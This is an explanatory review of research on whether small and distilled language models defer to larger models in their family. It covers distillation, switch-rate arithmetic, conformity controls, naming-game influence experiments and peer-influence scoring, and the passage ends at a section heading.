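# Deference of small and distilled language models to larger models of the same family

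## What deference means and how to tell it from good judgement

Companies that build large language models usually release them in families. A model family is a group of models that one developer publishes under one name and generation, in several sizes. Size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, range from about one billion parameters to 405 billion. The small models are cheap to run and fit on a phone, while the large ones answer more questions correctly. Many programs now use several models on one task, so a small model can receive the answer of its larger relative, meaning a bigger or more capable model of the same family.

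A model defers when it gives up its own first answer for another model's answer after seeing it. Suppose a small model answers a multiple-choice question with B. A program then shows it the answer of a larger model from the same family, which is C, and asks the question again. If the small model switches to C, it has deferred. The word describes only behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the small model respects the larger one, and a model can defer even when the prompt doesn't identify where the C came from.

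Agreement differs from deference in that the two models reach the same answer independently. Models of the same family often agree because they share so much of their training, and the final answers alone are not enough to distinguish this from deference. An experiment on deference therefore has to record the small model's first answer before showing it anything else. Conformity, a third term in this literature, means adopting the answer of a group of peers. Experiments on conformity usually plant a wrong answer in the group, as Solomon Asch did in his studies of people in the 1950s.

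The usual measure of deference is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a model changes to the other's answer. Because it counts only disagreements, the rate can be high even when a model changes few of its answers. If two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions and the small one switches on 40, its switch rate is 80%, but it has changed only 4% of its answers.

A high switch rate is a problem for some uses of a small model but not others. If a company runs a small model as a cheap check on a large one, the check is of little use when the small model switches to the large model's answer whenever the two differ. But a small model that consults a larger one on hard questions should switch most of the time.

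### How developers make the small members of a family

A small model might defer to a larger model in the same family because of something it learned in training. Testing this requires knowing what the small model learned from the large one, which varies a lot between families.

Many developers train every size of model from scratch, as with Llama 3.1, which comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The small model shares a developer, a design and much of its training text with the large one, but in this main phase of training it learns nothing from the large model. Pruning starts from a finished larger model and removes parts of its network. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

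According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made its two smallest Llama models, the 1B and 3B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single round. It then used distillation to recover performance lost in pruning, training the two models further with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. The students' targets were the teachers' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the students' sizes as 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters. The size gap, the ratio between two models' parameter counts, is about 6.5 between the 1B and 8B models and about 57 between the 1B and 70B models.

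Google gives more of the mathematics. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it trained its 27B model from scratch and its 2B and 9B models by distillation. An ordinary model learns from text in which exactly one next token is correct. A distilled one learns from the whole spread of probabilities that the teacher assigns. If $P_T(x \mid x_c)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ after the context $x_c$, and $P_S$ is the student's, training looks for the student that minimises

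$$\sum_{x} -P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c).$$

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. So training pushes the student to copy the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first, and its mistakes along with its knowledge. The team does not explicitly name the teacher, but its mention of a "target distillation from 27B to 9B" suggests it was the 27B. After this stage, the team also fine-tuned the models on example replies written mostly by a larger teacher.

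The team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with the teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for the next generation, except that the student learns from only 256 logits per token, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities.

Much less public information exists about distillation in the best-known commercial models. The Gemma team mentions in passing that Google also used distillation in Gemini 1.5. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published no comparable account of how they make their small GPT and Claude models. These may be distilled from the larger ones, as people often assume, but researchers who find a small GPT model deferring to a large one cannot cite distillation as the established cause. Developers also keep the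 sizes of these models secret, so researchers have to use the difference in benchmark scores in place of the size gap.

A model's base is the pretrained checkpoint (a saved state of a model) from which a developer fine-tuned it. A distilled model's base and teacher can be different models. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B, two small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that their teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and their bases were Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, which came from another company, Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1 had its own base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as the table of models in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows.

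The 1.5B student might defer to its base, its teacher, or a larger model from its base's family. These are different hypotheses, and an experiment could confirm one and refute the others. The base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is no larger than the student and lacks the student's training in reasoning. The teacher is large and capable, and Jang and colleagues could still detect its sentence patterns in the student's output. A larger Qwen2.5-Math model would be related to the base but never taught the student. These roles overlap more for Llama 3.2 1B, because the 8B model was both its origin and one of its teachers, though the 70B model was only a teacher.

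### When switching is the right answer

Deference sounds like a weakness. Simple arithmetic shows that it is often the best thing a small model can do.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of two-option questions correctly and a large model answers 85% correctly. Suppose first that their errors are independent, meaning that one model is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is. Only the large model is right on 0.40 × 0.85 = 34% of questions, and only the small model is right on 0.60 × 0.15 = 9%. They therefore disagree on 43% of questions, and the large model is right in 34/43, or 79%, of those disagreements.

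Now suppose the two models share many of their mistakes, as models from the same family might, and both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 6%. Their overall scores stay the same.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 51% | 57% |
| Only the large model right | 34% | 28% |
| Only the small model right | 9% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 12% |
| The two disagree | 43% | 31% |
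| Large model right when they disagree | 79% | 90% |

A small model with no other information should switch every time in both columns, because switching raises its score from 60% to 85%. A switch rate near 100% would then be good judgement rather than servility.

The switch rate also doesn't show how well the model chooses when to switch. In the column of independent errors, a small model that switches on 34 of every 43 disagreements scores 94% if it picks exactly those where the large model is right, and about 80% if it picks at random. It scores 76% if it switches on every question where it had been right and makes up the 34 from the rest. The switch rate is 79% in all three cases, so a study should also report the share of switches that go from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

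Shared errors also cause a second problem, which no measure of deference will detect. On a two-choice question, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so nothing flags the question for a second look. With independent errors, about one in ten of the pair's agreed answers is wrong (6 out of 57). With shared errors, more than one in six is wrong (12 out of 69). The small model also becomes less useful as a check, since the share of questions that it alone gets right falls from 9% to 3%. For a team worried that a small model gives way too easily, the questions that both models get wrong from the start may be a bigger problem.

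*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a public collection of test results, each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give a match one time in three. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, matched 97% of the time. This pair is an extreme case among related models because Meta built its Llama 3.2 vision models by adding image components to Llama 3.1 text models and left the language parameters unchanged, so the two are nearly the same model on text questions. More generally, models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size tend to match more often, as do pairs in which both models are accurate. A small model and its larger relative share a developer, which makes matches more likely, but differ greatly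 in size, which makes them less likely, so the overlap has to be measured for each pair.

### Answers that change with no peer present

Language models change their answers even when someone only asks them to think again, so a switch after seeing another model's answer often has a different cause. The arithmetic above assumes that the other model's answer caused every such switch.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to address this problem. They gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test across academic subjects, to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 copy-question pairs. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from its first answer. The first prompt contained the copy's own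 earlier answer and a request to reconsider. The second added the other four copies' answers, and the third also added their reasoning.

With no peer information, 37.0% of the answers changed. The share rose to 46.9% when the copy saw its peers' answers, and to 50.6% when it also saw their reasoning. In the condition with peers' answers but no reasoning, 55% of the changes came from pairs that had also changed when the copy was alone with its own answer, though not always to the same new answer. A researcher who ran only this condition would have missed that overlap and reported that nearly half of the answers gave way to peers.

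Hao and colleagues therefore reserve the term "strict conformity" for a narrow case. The copy must keep its answer when it reconsiders alone, change it when it sees the peers' answers, and change it to one that a peer had given. The rate is

$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{\text{pairs that meet all three conditions}}{\text{pairs that stay stable alone}} = \frac{960}{3{,}277} = 29.3\%.$$

Even this cleaner figure doesn't measure harm, because only 295 of the 960 cases went from a right answer to a wrong one. Another 349 went from wrong to right, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

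The size of the correction varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers with no peer present, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. These are not general rates, because they cover only the questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed (141 of 4,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 337 of 4,900 for Qwen3-Plus). On such questions, a raw switch rate for Qwen3-Plus would be very weak evidence of deference, since the model changes most of its answers even without a peer.

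Peer influence has to be measured case by case, because subtracting a model's overall rate of change without peers from its rate with them can hide it. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.83% of its answers after seeing its peers' answers, fewer than when it reconsidered alone, so the subtraction would give a negative influence. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have made a very unstable model more stable. Yet among the pairs that stayed stable when the model reconsidered alone, about 39% were cases of strict conformity, as calculated from their counts, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

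The control relies on a single call without peers, and single calls are noisy. Three identical first-round calls to GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, even with sampling randomness set to zero. A copy that kept its answer once might have changed it on the next try, so some of the strict cases are presumably chance. Several calls per condition would reduce this problem. The wording of the prompt also matters. On the same questions, asking GPT-4o to "answer again" changed 8.8% of answers, and asking it to "reconsider" changed 16.7%. If the prompt with a peer in it uses "reconsider" and the control uses "answer again", some of the difference in results will come from the wording.

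All the peers in this experiment were copies of the same model, so it doesn't show whether size affects deference. But any study of small and large models from the same family could use its method, and the experiment gives a reason to distrust studies that had no such method.

### Four comparisons that a claim of family deference needs

The claim that small models defer to larger models of the same family can mean that size matters, that being in the same family matters, that distillation causes the deference, or that the larger model's name does. Each of these needs its own comparison, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

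One test compares how often a small model switches its answer for a larger peer and for a peer of its own size. If it switches equally often for both, it is giving way to disagreement in general. Both peers should offer the same answer to the same question, or the larger one will win more often simply by being right more often. The test should also use the same number of peers of each size. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers for copies of GPT-4o that had started out wrong, accuracy was 14.0% with one correct peer and 61.2% with two. A larger model may also write more convincing reasons, in which case the experiment cannot show whether the reasons or the answer caused the switch. On questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead on them, a bare wrong answer from one peer misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20.0% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 23.4%. With a plausible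 wrong explanation attached, the figures were 37.2% and 54.4%.

One test is whether a small model follows a larger relative more often than an equally able outsider. If a small Llama followed a large Llama and a large Qwen equally often, it would be responding to ability, and family would add nothing. Matching the two large models by leaderboard score is not enough. In the worked example, both large models are right 85% of the time, but the one that shares the small model's errors is right in 90% of its disagreements with the small model, and the one with independent errors in only 79%. A small model that judged each case perfectly would therefore switch more often for a relative that shared its errors, without any favouritism. A fair test uses the same questions and the same pairs of answers for both large models.

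**Comparing a distilled student with an undistilled model of the same size** is the only one of the four comparisons that can show whether distillation causes deference. No published study appears to have done this. The Gemma team trained such a pair of 2B models but compared only their accuracy. The results would need careful interpretation, because distillation also affects how often the student should switch to the teacher's answer. It makes the student more accurate, which gives it less reason to switch. It may also give the student some of the teacher's errors, in which case the teacher would be right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements, and the student would have more reason to switch.

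Research on another trait shows that an explanation based on lineage can fail when undistilled models are included. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared how small models internally arrange true and false statements across different categories of fact, and found similar arrangements from model to model. Two models trained from scratch, with no teacher, ranked above both distilled families in the comparison, which counts against a shared history of distillation as the explanation, though it had seemed a natural one. The preprint is by a single independent researcher and does not deal with deference, so it is only a caution about method.

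A small model may respond to a peer's answer or to what the prompt says about the answer's source. To separate the two, a researcher can first run the experiment with prompts that say nothing about who the peers are. Hao and colleagues' prompts come close to this baseline, since they call the peers "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on and don't mention their reliability. The researcher can then add a true label, or a false one that credits the larger relative with another model's answer. If the switch rate changes with the label while the answer stays fixed, the label caused the change. The prompt should not include earlier rounds in which the larger model was right, because language models can pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to their weights (in-context learning). A few such rounds could teach a small model to follow any peer, whatever its name or family.

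## Mixed groups with no right answer: the larger model's choice usually wins

When a small model switches to the answer of a larger model in its family, that answer is usually more accurate, so influence is hard to separate from good judgement. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who Is the Influencer?* by using a task with no correct answer. They had groups of three models from one family exchange meaningless words and recorded whose word each group adopted. In all seven families tested, groups most often adopted the word of the largest or most capable model.

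### How the naming game works

The task is a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population without a leader settles on a shared vocabulary. In the main experiment, each group has 24 agents: eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model. Each agent is a model with a memory that lists the last 20 words it has received.

1. The program takes three random five-letter strings, such as *fmhja*, *hdsad* and *vokhg*, and assigns one to each model. These strings are the labels.
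2. It fills all 20 memory slots of every agent with the label of that agent's own model, so the group starts in complete disagreement.
3. It draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
4. It shows the speaker its memory and the three allowed labels in shuffled order, and the speaker outputs one label.
5. It adds that label to the listener's memory and deletes the listener's oldest entry. The speaker's memory stays as it was.
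6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for up to 60 rounds of 24 interactions each, or 1,440 interactions.

The program writes the label into the listener's memory automatically, so the listener makes no decision. A model can therefore influence the group only through what it outputs as the speaker, and any influence on the model also appears only in those outputs.

The prompt describes "both players" as choosing a label for the same thing, and the model's memory as holding labels from earlier partners. It includes no information about who the partners are, no request for agreement and no reward. Every message is five random letters, so the messages have no writing style. A small model in this game therefore can't recognise that a label came from a larger model of the same family, so the game is a strict version of the neutral baseline.

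The team ran 108 trials for each family. It rotated several sets of strings among the three models so that a preference for a particular string, such as *hdsad*, would help each model equally.

Groups made of one model provide a baseline. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, ran a similar game with copies of a single model whose memories started empty. The copies still came to agree, but the winning label differed from run to run. Tanaka's explanation is that a speaker has to output one label even when it is nearly undecided between three. That arbitrary choice partly determines the listener's next output, which in turn affects the next agent, until the whole group uses the same label. Minegishi and colleagues also found that the winning label varied by chance in groups of Claude Haiku 4.5. If size made no difference in a mixed group, each of the three models should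 win about a third of the time.

### Which model wins

The large model won most often and the small one least often in all seven families: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, and Anthropic's Claude 5. If the order were random, the chance of seeing it in all seven would be about 1 in 280,000. In Gemma 4, the 31B model's label won 78% of trials. The small models in the three families with public sizes (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5) won 7 to 9%.

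In the trials that Minegishi and colleagues plot, every agent's memory first fills with a mixture of labels, and then the whole group moves towards the large model's label. This includes the large model's own agents, so they don't simply stick to one label while the others adopt it.

A simpler version has two labels, with 12 agents of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one. Each pair of models played 48 trials, and chance is one half. With a memory of six slots, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 0.67 of trials, and Claude Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 0.81. Gemma 4 31B beat Gemma 4 E4B in 0.67, and Qwen 3.5 122B beat the 35B model in 0.83. The two lower figures each represent 32 wins to 16. If the trials were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Trials that share labels are not fully independent, so the evidence from those two pairs is a little weaker than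 that.

The team also varied the length of the memory:

| Share of trials won by the larger model | 6 slots | 10 slots | 20 slots | 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B against E4B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B against 35B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B against 14B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |

The paper reports both 0.67 and 0.73 for Gemma 4 at six slots, with the same design and no explanation. The difference is three trials out of 48, which is well within chance. For Qwen 2.5, the figure of 0.56 represents 27 wins to 21, so the larger model had no clear advantage at that memory length. At 40 slots, its win rate was 0.92. For GPT-5, a longer memory did not increase the larger model's win rate.

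Tanaka's model suggests why memory length might matter. A small bias towards one label decides the outcome more reliably when each message changes the listener less, because chance has less effect. A new label replaces a sixth of a six-slot memory but only a fortieth of a 40-slot one. The model also predicts that a bias has more effect in larger groups. Tanaka found this with GPT-4o, where the winning label varied in groups of 8 agents but was consistently the same in groups of 800. The evidence from mixed groups is less clear. With 20 slots, the large Gemma 4 model won 0.69 of trials in groups of 3, 0.50 in groups of 6, 0.53 in groups of 12 and 0.83 in groups of 24, with only 36 trials for each size. Even the groups of three, with one agent per model, favoured the large model at every memory length.

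### How far the size gap explains the result

The bigger model in a family has more influence, but comparing families shows that a bigger size gap doesn't mean a bigger advantage. Qwen 2.5 32B has about 2.3 times as many parameters as the 14B model, Qwen 3.5 122B about 3.5 times as many as the 35B, and Gemma 4 31B about eight times as many as E4B, counting E4B as four billion. Yet Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest win rate at 40 slots. Benchmark scores don't predict the win rates either. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B leads E4B by 15.8 points and Qwen 3.5 122B leads the 35B by only 1.4, but their win rates against those smaller models were similar. The Qwen model did better at 6 slots, the Gemma model did slightly better at 10 and 20, and they were level at 40.

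The order follows total size, not the amount of computation per token. Several of these models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion, while the small model in that family uses all 9 billion, but the 35B model still won more often.

Minegishi and colleagues ran one test across families, mixing three models of nearly equal size. Gemma 4 31B won 0.39 of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 0.36 and Qwen 3.5 27B won 0.25. The team concludes that no model clearly dominates, and that a model becomes the influencer mainly when the gap in "model size (i.e., model capability)" is large. There could still be a modest advantage. If this test used 108 trials, as the main experiment did, 0.25 would be nearly two standard errors below the one-third share expected if the models were equally influential.

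The three models are close in size but not in capability. Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2 on MMLU-Pro and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0, yet they won almost equally often. Qwen 3.5 27B won least, although even the 9B model in its family scores 82.5. If benchmark ability determined influence, Qwen 2.5 should have done badly. This is only one trio, but the result suggests that parameter count and benchmark score are not interchangeable measures of the size gap, at least in a game where knowledge doesn't help.

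### The consensus energy

To explain the results, Minegishi and colleagues describe a group as a ball rolling through a landscape with one well for each label. The position of the ball is the group's average output. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the probability of label $k$, averaged over all the agents, so that the three shares add up to 1. Tanaka had already used the sum of the squared shares, called the polarization, to measure how far a group has moved towards agreement. It is 1/3 when the labels are equally common and 1 when everyone outputs the same label. Minegishi and colleagues add a weight for each model and define the energy as

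$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{c(k)}\,\bar{x}_k^2.$$

Here $c(k)$ is the model whose agents started with label $k$, and $w_{c(k)}$ is that model's assertion strength, which the team estimates from the trials. When all agents output label $k$, the energy is $-w_{c(k)}/2$, so the label of the model with the highest assertion strength has the deepest energy well. For Gemma 4, the wells are at −1.72, −1.59 and −1.26, from the largest model to the smallest. In a group of identical models, all the wells are equally deep and the winning label is random.

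The group moves downhill, and how fast each label gains or loses depends on its pull. The pull of label $k$ is its strength times its current share, $p_k = w_{c(k)}\,\bar{x}_k$. The average pull, $p_{\text{avg}}$, is the sum of $\bar{x}_l\,p_l$ over all labels $l$, so each label counts in proportion to its share. Label $k$'s share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar{x}_k}{d\tau} = \bar{x}_k\,(p_k - p_{\text{avg}}).$$

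Time, $\tau$, is measured in full memory replacements, each about 20 rounds for a 20-slot memory. A label spreads when its pull is above average. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, where it describes strategies that spread when they do better than average.

For Gemma 4, the estimated strengths are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When all three labels have a share of 1/3, the average pull is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9 = 1.017, and the equation gives:

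| | 31B's label | 26B's label | E4B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Pull (strength × 1/3) | 1.147 | 1.063 | 0.840 |
| Pull minus the average | +0.130 | +0.047 | −0.177 |
| Rate of change (× 1/3) | +0.043 | +0.016 | −0.059 |

One round is a twentieth of a time unit, so the 31B model's label gains only about 0.2 percentage points in the first round. Chance can easily reverse such a small lead. But a label's pull depends on its share, so a lead helps it grow further. When the 31B model's label has 50% and the other two have 30% and 20%, it grows at a rate of 0.236, more than five times as fast as in the first round. A weaker model's label can benefit in the same way. If E4B's label reached 50% by luck while the 31B model's had 30%, E4B's would grow and the 31B model's would shrink.

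The strengths come from individual outputs. For each output, the team compared the label with the contents of the speaker's memory at that moment. If $m_k$ is label $k$'s share of the memory, the assumed probability that the agent outputs $k$ is

$$x_k = m_k\left[1 + w\left(m_k - \sum_l m_l^2\right)\right].$$

An agent with $w = 0$ outputs each label in proportion to how often that label appears in its memory. A higher $w$ makes the agent favour the majority label more. If there are two labels and one makes up 60% of the memory, the agent outputs that label 60% of the time at $w = 0$, 72% at E4B's $w$ and 77% at the 31B model's. The team fitted a separate term for the tendency to repeat the most recent label, so that this tendency would not inflate $w$.

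| Assertion strength | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

In these three families, strength rises with size, and the order of strengths matches the order of win rates in all nine pairs of models. The predicted change in each round correlates with the measured change at 0.65 for Gemma 4, 0.55 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5. However, Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same trial outcomes that the strengths are supposed to explain. They say that the match tests consistency and does not predict new data.

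The account has two other weaknesses. In the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the same fitting method could not separate the large model from the medium one, so the energy is untested in four of the seven families. The equation also unrealistically gives each label the strength of the model that started with it, even after other models begin to output it, and it fails in the trials that the small model wins. The energy should fall as a group approaches agreement, but in those trials it fell in only 72% of rounds for Gemma 4 and 42% for Qwen 3.5. The team tried a more realistic energy, in which each agent's strength applies to the label it currently outputs. This fitted the small model's wins better, but it made all three wells equally deep, so their depth no longer indicates which label should win.

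### Why a larger model might hold on to its label

The energy describes the large model's advantage but not its source, which lies partly in the rules of the game. On average, an agent moves the group only to the extent that its outputs differ from its memory. An agent with $w = 0$ passes labels on in the proportions it received them, so it leaves the balance unchanged. An agent with a high $w$ outputs its majority label more often than it received it, so it shifts the balance towards that label. At the start, the majority label in a large model's memory is its own. Labels from other agents enter its memory but change its outputs less than they would change a small model's.

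Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models have a higher $w$ because of in-context learning. The memory is part of the prompt, so outputting its most common label means continuing a pattern in the prompt, and larger models are generally better at that. On this view, the small model follows its own memory more loosely, and the large model's steadier output gradually fills that memory without the small model recognising anything superior about the large one.

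Earlier research gives the conjecture some support. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on examples with deliberately reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked "negative". Small models largely ignored the reversal and relied on what they had learned in pretraining, while large ones could follow the examples. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found a similar pattern in Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In these tasks the prompt contradicts prior knowledge, but a model has no prior knowledge about *fmhja*. The 2023 paper's tests with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" are a closer parallel, and the ability to learn from those examples also appeared mainly in larger models.

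Other naming games suggest that steadiness doesn't always rise with size. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran groups of ten identical agents using the same three Qwen 2.5 models. When the agents could remember earlier interactions, the 7B and 32B groups ended in agreement in all 18 runs. The 14B groups did so in only 6 of 18, although they had reached agreement at some point in every run. They did worse with a ten-interaction memory than with a three-interaction one. The game differed in several ways, including its ten labels and a prompt that included rewards for matching a partner. Still, if steadiness increased with size, the 14B model should have fallen between the other two.

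Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, may matter as well. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied it in groups of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B. The listener in their game had a list of words and was asked "Do we add w to the list?", where w was a proposed word. Raising the temperature made the Llama groups slower to agree, barely affected the Mistral groups and made the Phi-3 groups faster. At the highest temperature, Phi-3 rejected about 70% of the words already on its list, while the smaller Mistral model accepted nearly all of them. Some of this may reflect how each model interpreted the question, since "no" is a sensible answer when the word is already on the list. Even so, consistency in such games depends on the model's design, the temperature and possibly the wording,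 and any of these could differ between members of a family.

A direct test of the conjecture would measure each model's assertion strength outside the group and then predict the winner of new trials. Minegishi and colleagues leave this as an open question. They queried 18 models in isolation with 66 made-up memories each, and found that every model was more likely to output a label when that label filled more of its memory. But they used these results only to justify tracking agents by their memories, and took the assertion strengths in the energy from the group trials.

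### Larger models also follow majorities more

If larger models amplify whatever is most common in their prompt, they should also follow a majority of their peers more closely. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "gun control" and "gun rights" to "cats" and "dogs". They showed a model a list of the opinions of the other agents in a group, usually 49 of them, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt didn't include the model's own earlier choice. For almost every model and pair, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

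$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. The bias $h$ is positive if the model leans towards the first opinion. The majority force $\beta$ measures how closely the model follows the group, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the group is split 60 to 40, so that $m = 0.2$, a model with no bias chooses the majority opinion 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$, in line with the split, and 77% of the time when $\beta = 3$.

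The team compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families: Gemma 3 27B and 12B, Qwen3 32B and 14B, and Qwen 2.5 32B and 14B. In every family, the larger model had the higher majority force for most of the opinion pairs. The difference was strong only in Qwen 2.5, where the larger model also had much weaker biases. In the other two families, the larger model's biases were slightly stronger than the smaller model's. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reported an earlier result in the same direction. Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus agents agreed on an arbitrary choice in all 20 runs, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model in the same family, never did.

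Majority force and assertion strength measure nearly the same thing. When two options are almost evenly split and the model has no bias, their formulas agree if $\beta = 1 + w/2$. A model that copies the proportions in its prompt has $w = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and a higher value of either means it exaggerates the majority. Qwen 2.5 32B and 14B appear in both studies, and the larger model scored higher on both measures.

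In the naming game, the models that follow majorities most closely also lead the group, because a large model's memory starts with 20 copies of its own label, and that is the majority it follows at first. If its memory came to hold mostly a smaller model's label, the same habit would make it spread that label. By the fitted formula, when E4B's label makes up 60% of a two-label memory, the 31B model outputs that label 77% of the time and E4B outputs it 72% of the time. Influence in the game therefore depends on whose answers fill the prompt as well as on size, and a small model's label would need to enter the large model's memory early to win.

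This pattern may be limited to questions with no right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that large models conform less than small ones when peers push a wrong answer to a factual question, perhaps because large models have knowledge that contradicts the majority's answer.

### From the naming game to deference within a family

The naming game is good evidence that a larger model can steer smaller models in its family without being right or being recognised. It is weaker evidence of deference, because the program chose each agent's first label and the prompt presented the memory as labels from earlier partners. A small model that switches to the large model's label goes against the majority of labels in its memory, but the prompt doesn't identify that majority as the model's own view. The study also reports how often labels won, but not how often each model switched.

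The results also cannot show that family matters. In every trial with models of different sizes, all the models came from one family, and the only test across families used models of similar size. Opus 5 might steer a small Gemma or Qwen model as easily as it steers Haiku 4.5. The in-context learning account predicts that it would, because the account depends only on how strongly each model amplifies its memory. Saab and Abdallah did mix models of different families and sizes, and some of those groups stayed divided even though agents from different families interacted often and each model could reach agreement among its own copies. But their agents didn't start with a label for each model, so those runs don't show whether a large model has less influence on small models from other families than on those from its own.

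No trial compared a distilled small model with an undistilled one of the same size, either. A student could inherit from its teacher a tendency to follow prompts loosely or closely, which would affect its assertion strength. But the experiment gives no reason to think that a student learns to follow its teacher in particular. The labels were random strings assigned in rotation, so a student had no inherited preference to rely on and no sign of which label was its teacher's.

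Two of the seven families mix model generations, so they do not strictly compare size. The Gemini models are 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and the group labelled Claude 5 includes Haiku 4.5, which is from an earlier generation than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Newer training could explain some of the advantage in both families. The evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5, whose parameter counts are public.

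The agents exchanged single labels and never explained their choices. When peers give reasons, larger models lose their advantage in mixed pairs, according to *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026).

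## Exchanging answers and reasons: does size still give influence?

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, two models exchanged answers with short explanations instead of the random strings used in the naming game. A small model often shifted its larger relative's answers about as much as the larger model shifted the small one's. The outcome depended more on which model received the explanation than on which model gave it.

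The team tested the models on three tasks: labelling a sentence as sarcastic or literal (Sarcasm), answering yes or no to a factual question (Commonsense), and labelling a text as positive or negative (Sentiment). The three datasets contain 238,682 items in total. Within families, the team paired Gemma 3 27B with 4B, Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 72B with 7B. It also paired the three large models with one another and with GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. All seven models ran in compressed form, at four bits per parameter.

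### How the influence score works

1. Both models label the same item ten times, independently, and give a short explanation each time.
2. The program picks out pairs of outputs in which the two models disagree.
3. It shows one model, the receiver, its own label and explanation together with the peer's, and asks it to reconsider. It does this ten times as well.
4. It swaps the roles and repeats step 3, so each model is both receiver and peer on the same items.

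The score compares how often the receiver gives the peer's label before and after seeing it. Suppose the receiver calls a sentence sarcastic in 2 of 10 tries on its own, and in 9 of 10 after a peer argues for "sarcastic". The shift is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The influence score averages these upward shifts and runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the receiver always changes its label). Downward shifts go into a separate backfiring score, which runs from −1 to 0.

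The items on which two models disagree fall into seven types, depending on whether each model gave one label consistently or sometimes gave both. The final score weights the seven types equally, even though some are far more common than others. An influence score can therefore differ from a switch rate, and the difference matters for one of the families.

### Large and small relatives

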